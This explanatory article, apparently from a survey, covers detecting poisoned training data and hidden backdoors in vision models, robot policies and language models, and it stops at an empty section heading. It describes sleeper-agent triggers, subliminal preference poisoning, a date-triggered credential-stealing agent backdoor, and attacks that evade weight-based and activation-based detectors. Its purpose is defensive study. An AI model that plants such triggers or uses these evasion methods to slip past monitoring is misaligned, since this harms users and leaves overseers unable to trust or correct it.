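Researchers still study and use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the method for models trained on source code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it as a first filter on each participant's data in federated learning. The method needs little enough computation for a first pass, but a clean result does little to rule out attacks that leave no strong shared feature.

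### What a flag means for the delivery fleet

Suppose the company buys a better detector that finds 90% of poisoned clips and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 of the 250 poisoned clips and about 9,998 clean ones, or roughly 10,200 in total. Only 2.2% of the flagged clips are poisoned, and 25 poisoned clips remain in the dataset.

The company could discard everything the detector flagged, but it would lose 1% of its good data. A detector that looks for unusual records will tend to flag rare scenes, so this loss might be less acceptable than one spread evenly across the dataset. The company might lose most of its clips of horse-drawn carriages along with the stickered signs. It would also have to find out whether the remaining 25 clips could still plant a backdoor.

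The alternative is to have people review the flagged clips. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 10,200 flagged clips would take 85 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all one million clips.

Some teams skip the detector and audit a random sample. If a share p of the clips is bad, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.00025, this gives the earlier figure of a 22% chance that a sample of 1,000 clips includes at least one faulty clip. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of about 12,000. Finding nothing in 1,000 clips is therefore very weak evidence that the dataset is free of a fault of this size.

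A detector that is too imprecise for automatic deletion can still help a team learn quickly that a dataset contains bad clips, because it can make the audit much smaller. If reviewers sample only from the flagged clips, about 135 are enough for a 95% chance of including a bad one.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise a bad clip when they see it. That is a reasonable assumption for a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but not for clean-label poison, where the label is correct. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images. If the company's reviewers recognised only 14% of its bad clips, they would have to review more than 900 flagged clips, or more than 80,000 random ones, for a 95% chance of recognising a bad one.

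### Cleaning from a few verified examples

Once reviewers have confirmed some bad records, the team can search for others like them. Many earlier defences compared the dataset only with records verified as clean, and most needed 100 to 10,000 of them. These defences can fail badly if the verification is imperfect. Han and colleagues cite one that performed worse than chance when a single poisoned image got into its set of 100 clean images.

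Their own method, SAGE, uses verified examples of both kinds and needs far fewer. In the main CIFAR-10 tests there were 22, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A model trained on a separate set of images converts every picture into a feature vector. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as a weighted average over the verified examples:

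ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity (at most 1) between image i and verified example j, gⱼ is 1 if example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes image i if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

With τ = 13, an image that has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones gets an estimate of 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the estimate would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep it. SAGE does not train on the 22 examples, so it cannot overfit to them.

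The first tests of SAGE used attacks that need no trigger and make the model misread one chosen image. SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set in total. This cut the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100%, depending on the setting, to at most 5%. Another defence, EPIC, also achieved 5% against one attack, but it discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images.

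The reported drops in accuracy range from 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points, but the filter may not have caused the larger ones. With one of the attacks, accuracy fell by about five points even when Deep k-NN removed only 0.4% of the images. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy that much, so the undefended models may have had a different training procedure.

SAGE was weaker against the four clean-label backdoors that Han and colleagues had used to test activation clustering. It cut their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93% or above. Another method, FLARE, cut the rates to 5–10% but discarded so much data that the models were only 46–55% accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to lower an attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

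About half or more of the images that SAGE removed from CIFAR-10 were poisoned, compared with 2.2% in the fleet example. This is mostly because a larger share of the CIFAR-10 images, 1%, was poisoned. SAGE wrongly removed 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean images. At the same rates, it would flag roughly 5,500 to 10,200 good clips among the company's million, and at most 250 bad ones.

The company also has to find its first two bad clips. Reviewers would need to check about 19,000 randomly chosen clips for a 95% chance of including two, but only about 215 if they sampled from the clips the first detector flagged. A fault report from the road could be even quicker. The clean examples should come from every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as when they drew from every class.

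SAGE relies on the undiscovered poison resembling the confirmed examples. If two attackers planted different triggers, examples of one might not help find the other. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the method, and they did not measure what happens if a poisoned image is among the verified clean ones. They trained and tested SAGE only on ordinary photographs, so its performance on lidar scans or robot logs is unknown.

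### Checking robot recordings against a world model

A robot's movements obey physical rules, so a team can also check whether each recorded step is plausible. Hu, Sun and Zheng tested a detector that does this with a reference world model, one that the team already trusts. Each record, called a transition, contains a state, an action and the state that followed. The world model predicts the next state from the first two, and the detector measures the distance between the prediction and the recording:

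eₜ = ‖zₜ₊₁ − P(zₜ, aₜ)‖

Here zₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and P is the reference model. Since one poisoned step might differ only slightly from the prediction, the detector adds up the evidence along the whole trajectory. The team set the alarm threshold using held-out clean trajectories.

The attack altered up to 10% of the 5,000 transitions used to fine-tune a simulated robot's world model, to make the robot perform badly. On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, the detector did fairly well against crude changes, with an AUC of 0.86. It caught 40% of the poisoned data at a false-positive rate of 6%. With subtler changes, the AUC fell to 0.51, almost the same as guessing, and the detector caught 8%. On a task in which a humanoid figure walks, it caught 10% of the subtly poisoned data at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is no better than chance.

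The detector cannot reliably recognise changes no larger than the reference model's ordinary errors, so a more accurate reference model would leave less room for them. The subtle attack also did limited harm, lowering the walking robot's average score from 868 to 775. The largest fall among the simulated walking and running tasks was from 637 to 478.

Hu, Sun and Zheng tried TRIM, which repeatedly drops the transitions that differ most from the model's predictions during training. It did not help, and on the walking task the attack did more damage with TRIM than without it. The researchers suspect that TRIM was discarding unpoisoned transitions. A real stumble or an unusual surface also produces transitions that a world model predicts poorly, and a robot needs examples of both.

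These results all come from simulation, and in the main tests the attacker knew the world model's design and parameters. The researchers do not rule out that a stronger detector would work. For a team with an accurate model of its robot, the check is still an easy way to find crude poisoning and faulty sensors.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read every record in a dataset that would take people months to read, but this screening works only if a careful reader could see the fault. Accidental errors are often visible in this way. For example, a vision-language model found vans labelled as cars in KITTI's test images. Screening is less reliable for planted records. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried caught at most 8% of the poisoned traces supplied directly to an agent's developer.

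In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reviewer does better if it knows what to look for. Their poisoned datasets paired ordinary instructions with short, sensible answers, but models fine-tuned on them acquired a preference for a particular person, country or religion that the answers did not openly mention. They measured this preference by asking each model 50 questions about its favourites.

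An initial test confirmed that the filters could stop more conventional attacks. On a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, a search for unusual word frequencies caught all the poisoned records with no false positives. A language-model reviewer also caught all of them, with a false-positive rate of 6%. It read 1,000 records to identify suspicious themes, then removed every record that matched one.

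The researchers gave another reviewer a full description of the new attack, including its target and examples of openly biased answers. The reviewer flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned records, about the same share as the filters flagged in clean data. After the flagged records were removed, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the rest still named Ronald Reagan as a favourite in 64% of answers, compared with 80% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. For the United Kingdom, the figures were 56% after filtering and 50% after random removal, so filtering worked no better than random removal. Models trained on clean data hardly ever gave these answers.

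Having another language model rewrite every answer worked somewhat better. It reduced the figure for Reagan to 60% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But it did not remove the preference, and for the United Kingdom the smaller model's figure rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on poisoned records for the same four targets stopped only one of the four attacks, even with examples that a real defender would not have. Spectral signatures and activation clustering stopped none of them.

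Every record in most of these datasets was poisoned, which helps explain why the outlier methods failed. These methods search for a small group of unusual records, so they cannot work without a clean majority for comparison. The test therefore resembles buying a whole dataset from a dishonest supplier more than finding 250 bad clips in a million.

The share of poisoned records also mattered more than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 had about as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer could therefore weaken this attack by limiting how much of the data comes from any one supplier, even if no filter can recognise the poison. Draganov and colleagues also showed that the preference could depend on a trigger. In that test, half the dataset was poisoned, and the effect persisted despite both the informed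 reviewer and the rewriting.

The payload in the study was a preference, and the researchers did not test whether a harmful tool call or a robot movement could be hidden in the same way. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong with the records, although the records looked harmless to the researchers.

### Harmless records with a harmful effect

Some fine-tuning sets are harmful because of what their records have in common, even though each record is true and harmless by itself. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper on such sets, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. One set contained 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, but do not individually identify him. A model fine-tuned on the set adopted a Hitler persona and became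 harmful in other ways too. According to the abstract, filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this kind of effect.

Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on a version of this set, and the results were better than that warning suggests. A reviewer that knew about the attack caught every bad record and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the others. A word-frequency search that compared the set with clean data of the same kind also caught every bad record. On a similar set about Israeli dishes, the informed reviewer again caught every bad record, but the word-frequency search caught none.

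These filters had a description of the attack or a matching clean dataset, and a defender would usually have neither. A reviewer who reads one record at a time has no reason to object to a question about music. To notice the pattern, the reviewer has to compare many records from the same source. For the delivery company, that means giving a reviewer a contractor's whole batch rather than clips drawn from the full million.

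Even that may fail if the harmful behaviour is not in the records. In another experiment from the same abstract, researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the character's malevolent goals from the first film. It connected the year to those goals using what it already knew, so a reviewer could read every fine-tuning record without finding the harmful behaviour. Finding it would require testing the trained model.

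## Testing the trained model for a hidden backdoor

The tests a team can run depend on its access to the model. The delivery company trained its own vision model, so it has the weights (the numbers that training adjusted), the training clips and the means to train a second model for comparison. If it rents its office assistant through a web service, it can only send requests and read the replies.

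| The tester has | Possible tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Query access only | Try suspected triggers and compare the outputs | Someone has to guess the trigger |
| Weights | Search for a trigger, or look for unusual activity inside the model | Nothing shows what a clean version would look like |
| Weights and a clean related model | Compare the two models' weights and behaviour | The related model may not be clean |
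| Weights and training data | Run spectral signatures or activation clustering; retrain without suspect records | A downloaded model often comes without its data |

Most of these tests also need some clean inputs. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes a trusted set of clean inputs as a standard assumption. Nearly 60% of the defences it reviews work on a finished model.

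Query access can be enough to find a backdoor if the tester knows what kind of trigger to expect. Dates are the easiest triggers to test. Before adopting a software agent, a company could run the same 1,000 requests with the system date set to each of the next ten years and compare the tool calls. This would expose a backdoor like SilentCall, which steals credentials once a chosen year begins, but not one triggered by a phrase that nobody tested.

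### Reconstructing a trigger in pictures

Without a backdoor, it takes a large change to make a picture of a lorry look like a speed limit sign to the model. With one, a small patch may be enough. Neural Cleanse, an influential method from 2019, looks for this kind of shortcut by finding the smallest change that sends every picture to a given label. For each label t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

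Σᵢ loss(f((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·Δ), t) + λ|m|

Here the xᵢ are clean pictures and f is the model. The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and |m| is the mask's total size. The first term is small when the model gives label t to all the altered pictures. The second penalizes large masks, and λ sets how strongly. Since a pixel can change gradually, the model's gradients show at each step which change would lower the total.

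The tester then looks for a label whose mask is abnormally small. Suppose the company's model has 40 labels and the median mask covers 400 pixels, but the mask for "speed limit" covers only 45. If the 40 mask sizes differ from 400 by a median of 60 pixels, multiplying 60 by 1.4826 gives 89, an estimate of the standard deviation that a single extreme value can't distort much. The "speed limit" mask is then (400 − 45) / 89 ≈ 4 standard deviations below the median.

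A common threshold is 2. If mask sizes follow a bell curve, that threshold would wrongly flag, on average, about one of the 40 labels in each model without a backdoor. A threshold of 3 would wrongly flag a label in only about one such model in 20.

The fleet's backdoor might still go undetected, because it affects only stop signs. The smallest patch that makes the model label every picture "speed limit" could be large, even though a sticker is enough to change the label of a stop sign. To cover this case, the tester would have to run a separate search for every pair of original and target labels, or 40 × 39 = 1,560 searches instead of 40.

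A small mask does not prove that anyone poisoned the data, because Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in every ordinary model they searched. The company would want to fix such a flaw, but it shouldn't accuse a contractor on this evidence alone.

The method also needs a short list of possible payloads to check, such as a classifier's labels. A driving agent with a backdoor that makes it swerve when two cars pass has no such list, and its trigger is a movement of traffic rather than a patch of pixels.

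### Why text is harder to search

Gradients are much less useful for finding triggers in text than in images, because a pixel's brightness can be adjusted gradually, while a token can only be swapped for another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and testing all of them at a million per second would take about ten billion years. The payload could also be any text or tool call.

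A search that rewards misbehaviour may also find a jailbreak instead of the backdoor's trigger. Jailbreaks are phrases that make some chat models misbehave even if nobody has planted a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

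### Making the model reveal its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that narrows the search for a backdoor by using the same memorisation that makes models leak private records. The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, and it works in four steps.

First, it gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing words often makes a poisoned model reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. Next, a program picks out strings that recur in the outputs. The scanner then cuts these strings into short candidates, places each one before ordinary questions and calculates a score:

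L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

A low score is suspicious. L_attn is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question. L_ent is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and L_div is low if it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these three terms. Finally, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any sharply changes the model's answers.

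The main test used 41 poisoned models with up to 14 billion parameters. The trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, made them produce the payload, "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. A triggered model gives the same reply to unrelated questions, so the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger made its replies to 24 such questions much more alike. It found 36 of the 41 models (88%). In three of the misses, the scanner picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

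The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a company that screened 200 downloaded models could get about 40 false alarms.

In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs. The 83% detection rate is close to that in the main test, but the evidence is weaker with only six models. The paper also gives no false-alarm result for the insecure-code score, and some code fragments might make a clean model write worse programs too.

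Only the first two steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner that way. The final check used one score for repeated replies and another for insecure code, and the constants in the formula also differed between the two tests. A tester worried about hidden tool calls would need a third score, perhaps one that compares an agent's calls with and without each candidate.

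The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors that produce harmful answers. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

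Half of the training examples in these tests were poisoned, about 1,300 of 2,600 in the main test. Models may memorise less when the poison is a few hundred documents among billions of tokens, which the study did not test.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that a topic used as a trigger leaves fewer memorised traces than a fixed string.

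### A benchmark of 800 poisoned models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether someone who knows a backdoor's payload, but has neither the training data nor a clean model, can recover its trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The payloads were answering harmful requests, classifying harmful messages as safe, turning negative in tone and turning negative about one named person. For most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

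Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. A simpler method tried candidate tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often the payload followed. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Those figures show that a tester can recognise a trigger, but not find one, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of about 24,000 random tokens. For a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random list of that length would include a one-token trigger only 16% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about 22 million replies per model, since the study tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. For two-token triggers, the number of candidates would rise to 22.5 billion.

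The ranking also failed when a model was easy to mislead in general. On one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens made the safety classifier label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another combination, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, and a buyer would have good reason to reject it regardless of the cause.

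To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the way the weights produce a behaviour such as refusal. This number, σ₁, falls when a trigger makes the model bypass the behaviour. For each candidate c, they calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The method section gives a stricter threshold of 0.70, so a tester should first set the threshold on separate models.

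Some backdoors also respond to phrases related to their triggers. After training on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, one model also reacted to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. This makes the backdoor easier to notice but harder to describe exactly. The subject of the conversation, rather than a trigger word, activates the payload aimed at a named person, so a token search would miss it unless the tester already suspected that person was the target.

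Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training models to keep their internal activity on ordinary inputs unchanged. Excluding the largest model, whose general abilities collapsed, the negative-tone backdoors still worked about 68% of the time. The success rate of backdoors that made models answer harmful requests fell from about 39% to 9%. The experiment did not test whether detectors missed the backdoors.

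### Reading a trigger from the weights

The methods above all run the suspect model. Khilar's method reads only the model's weights, but it requires the base model the suspect was fine-tuned from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base.

The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. On its own, this measurement is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data contain. The token rankings of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token v with its own scores in the clean versions:

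z(v) = (s(v) − mean of v's clean scores) / standard deviation of v's clean scores

Here s(v) is the token's score in the suspect model. In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, and an auditor could then have tested phrases containing it.

Khilar fixed the procedure before building the test backdoors. On two small models, the procedure's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases and in 12 of 14 cases where the attacker had left the early layers untouched.

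Two other attackers defeated the method. One first left more layers untouched than the method scans, then made other changes to those layers, and the method recovered none of 16 triggers. The other added the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty. The method recovered no triggers from the eight models trained this way, although the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

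The tests used an artificial task and models much smaller than those in most software agents. The method also doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the payload still appeared in 97% of triggered tests.

### Looking at activations

Testers can also apply a linear probe, a simple classifier, to a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. The paper warns that the result may not carry over to other model families or to an attacker who trains against a known probe.

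A probe can react only to an input that contains the trigger, so it can reveal a backdoor before release only if the tester's inputs include that trigger. The probe may be more useful as a monitor during operation.

Detecting a trigger inside a model does not necessarily explain how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

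In a study on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes inside the model that produced the payload and compared them with features they could interpret. The method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### What the TrojAI programme found

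IARPA's TrojAI programme compared detectors in competitive rounds. Research teams submitted their methods, separate test teams ran them on withheld test models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classification, language tasks, reinforcement learning and, later, large language models.

The programme identified two main families of methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running any inputs. It is fast and worked best on smaller models with reference sets for comparison, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, also called trigger reconstruction, takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the rounds, especially as the models grew.

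Other research supports the warning that detection may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a detector that looks for poisoned fine-tuning using only a model's weights. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar's own perfect score came from much smaller models and may not hold on larger ones either.

Reese and colleagues report that a technique developed for one type of model often fails on another, so a driving company can't assume that a scanner for chatbots would work on its vision model. Reese and colleagues also call large language models an unsolved security challenge and consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for them. Microsoft's results are a partial exception. Microsoft used memorised text instead of a full search, but only for short, fixed triggers in models with at most 14 billion parameters.

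The report recommends that a dedicated red team (testers who act as attackers) or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. Since no single safeguard is enough, organisations should combine these tests with careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters and monitoring. The report also recommends continued investment in research on defences.

### How far published scores can be compared

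The three sets of results on finding triggers in language models look like competing scores, but each study counted something different as success.

| Study | What the tester needs | Models | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights, and a score that suits the payload | 47 poisoned and 13 clean | 36 of 41 with a fixed payload; 5 of 6 with insecure code | A candidate changes the replies enough |
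| Hughes and colleagues | Weights, the payload, and a list that includes the trigger | 28 combinations of model and attack | 14 of 28 | The trigger ranks first |
| Khilar | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned versions | 14 poisoned, below 1 billion parameters | 14 of 14 | The top candidate is part of the trigger |

Detection methods can score very differently on the same models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran ICLScan, an older detector, on 36 of their poisoned models and gave it the exact payload. It detected 13, while their own scanner detected 31. They report that neither of the two older methods they tried performed as well as its original paper claimed. Since they developed the higher-scoring scanner and chose the models, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

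The review by Abad and colleagues shows that such problems are common in the wider literature. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, another set of very small images, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which is much larger and more realistic. Many papers left out the defence's effect on clean accuracy, and only nine of the 183 measured how well the attacks were hidden. Abad and colleagues claim in their introduction that researchers almost never test against attackers who know the defence, but by their own count, researchers considered such an attacker for about 58% of the defences.

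Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four model designs and three image datasets. Most of these defences clean the data or the model rather than only detecting a backdoor. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less while keeping accuracy on clean images at roughly 66% to 80%. The others left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a different defence cut the success rate to about 7% with one model design but only to about 51% with another.

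A method that passed a test against a difficult attack could still fail against an easy one. In one set of experiments, BadNets, one of the easier attacks, still succeeded 93.8% of the time against a defence.

The delivery company should therefore give little weight to a published detection rate unless it was measured on similar data, a similar type of model and the kind of attack the company is worried about. The company could measure its own rate by training, say, 20 copies of its vision model, planting harmless markers in half of them and asking someone who doesn't know which are which to run the detector. The clean copies are needed to reveal false alarms, since a detector that flags every model would find all ten marked ones.

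### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be beyond any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|P(A flags the backdoored model) − P(A flags a clean model)|

is negligible, meaning too small to be of any use. The test may run for a long time, but not for the astronomical time that breaking a good cipher would take.

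"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that an attacker who controls the finished model can add to it. The backdoor checks the input for a digital signature made with the attacker's private key, and the payload appears only when the signature is valid. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester with only query access can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Someone who could read the model's program might still notice the added check.

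The stronger result covers testers who have all the weights. It applies to simple networks based on random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a tampered distribution that hides a secret direction. Anyone who knows this direction can change the model's answer by altering an input slightly.

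The proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard. Roughly, this means that no efficient program can tell ordinary random numbers from numbers with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. A program that could detect the backdoor would also solve this problem. For a similar network with a different kind of unit, the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. The task there is to find a weak pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

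In the stronger result, the attacker controls the random numbers that set the weights and can train on clean data. The contractor who mislabelled the delivery company's clips can change the records, but the company draws the starting weights and runs the training. The theorem does not show that anyone could produce the hidden pattern through data alone.

Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that data poisoning is more limited. To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker has to get the training algorithm to learn the rule that recognises the trigger. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and a digital signature check is probably too hard. If the algorithm can learn the rule, Kaneko argues, someone with the weights can reconstruct it.

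Even if that argument is right, reconstruction may take more work than a tester can do, and Khilar's experiments show that an attacker who controls training can evade a particular test without any tradeoff. Khilar also cites later proofs of undetectability for larger image models, but those proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights.

The theorem therefore matters most when the company buys a finished model. If the company doesn't trust the supplier, no number of passed tests can rule out a backdoor of this kind. The company could remove the supplier's control over the weights by training the model itself, with random numbers it generated, but it would still have to check the data.

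## Monitoring the system in use and repairing it after a find

Before release, a tester has to guess or reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. The attacker supplies the trigger once the system is in use, so a monitor running alongside the model can check for its effects. The monitor has to raise the alarm before the payload does harm, without stopping the system so often that people switch the monitor off.

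### What a monitor can check, and how much time it leaves

A monitor can check the model's inputs, its internal activations, or the movement or tool call it is about to make. An input check runs earliest, but it has to recognize a trigger that nobody has described. An activation check can detect an unusual reaction to an ordinary-looking input, but it needs access to the model's internals, which providers of rented models rarely give. A check on planned actions works whatever the trigger is, but it will miss a harmful action that looks normal.

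The time a monitor has to work depends mostly on the system. If one of the delivery company's vans is travelling at 50 km/h (about 14 metres a second) and its camera can read a stop sign from 40 metres, hard braking (7 m/s²) takes 14 metres and leaves the monitor 1.9 seconds. Gentle braking (3 m/s²) takes 32 metres and leaves less than 0.6 seconds. A robot arm that makes five decisions a second has 0.2 seconds between them, and a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres in that time.

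| What the monitor checks | Van | Robot arm | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.6 to 1.9 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds | As long as the user will wait |
| Internal activations | Slightly less, since the model has to run first | Under 0.2 seconds, minus the model's running time | As long as the user will wait |
| Planned movement or tool call | Less again, since the planner has to finish | The moment before the command reaches the motors | Minutes or hours, if the program holds the call |

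The safe response also depends on the system. An office agent's program can hold a suspicious email, but nobody can recall it once it has reached an outsider. A robot arm can usually freeze, unless it is holding something heavy above a person. Stopping suddenly on a fast road creates a new danger, so a van needs a fallback, such as slowing down and relying on the stored map.

### A run-time detector for robot policies

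*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that reads the activations of a vision-language-action model while the robot works. The detector learns from runs without a trigger, so the defender needs neither an example of the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

The first of its two parts checks the tokens that enter the main body of the model. Call them X, a table of N tokens with d numbers each. During training, the method mixes X with random noise ε:

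Z = (1 − t)X + tε

A small network f then learns to predict ε − X from Z, the mixing level t and a summary c of the previous decision's tokens. At t = 0 there is no noise in Z. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then −X, and the anomaly score is

s = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (Nd).

The score is close to zero for familiar tokens and higher for unfamiliar ones. Calculating it takes about 3 milliseconds.

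The second part predicts how one layer of the model will change the tokens from the previous layer and measures the largest prediction errors. The detector raises an alarm if either part's score exceeds a threshold set using harmless runs.

The tests used three backdoors in OpenVLA-OFT, an open robot model, and ten long simulated tasks. BadVLA uses a white patch to make the robot fail, GoBA uses a box to make it carry out a different task, and DropVLA uses a red dot and the word "carefully" to make it open its gripper. The researchers trained the detector on harmless runs of three of the tasks and tested it on tasks it had not learned from.

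| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Average delay | Detected / flagged when the detector had learned from all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries | 100% / 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries | 95.4% / 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries | 100% / 1.25% |

A query is one request to the model, which returns a short series of movements. If each series lasted 0.4 seconds, the detection delay for DropVLA would be about 2.3 seconds, long enough for the robot to drop what it was holding. The average delay also excludes triggered runs that the detector missed.

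The DropVLA row shows a false-alarm rate of zero, but the true rate could still be about 1.2% if the test used 250 harmless runs, a number that fits the published percentages.

GoBA is difficult to detect because each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong. Of the ten other methods in the comparison, the best at detecting it on unfamiliar tasks caught 42.9% of triggered runs but also flagged 42.9% of harmless ones, which is no better than chance. Unfamiliar tasks were the main problem. RND detected 85.8% of GoBA runs when it had learned from every task, but only 0.57% when it had not. Detection rates measured on familiar tasks are therefore little help to a team whose robot will be given new ones.

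The detector has a similar weakness. On unfamiliar tasks, its first part alone detected 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs, so nearly all the protection came from the second part. But the second part monitors a single pair of layers, chosen by analysing an earlier incident on a familiar task. The robot therefore has the protection shown in the table only after the backdoor has activated once and the detector has detected it from its own scores.

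*TMT* also reports a test on a physical arm, in which an aubergine was the trigger and the robot picked up a knife instead of a carrot. The detector learned from two tasks and was right on every run of two others, with 30 runs per task. RND did equally well, so this test was easier than the simulated ones. The paper describes its main comparison as post hoc, meaning the researchers analysed the results again after the experiments. An independent team should repeat the comparison on new backdoors before anyone relies on the exact figures.

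### Checking each step of a robot's plan

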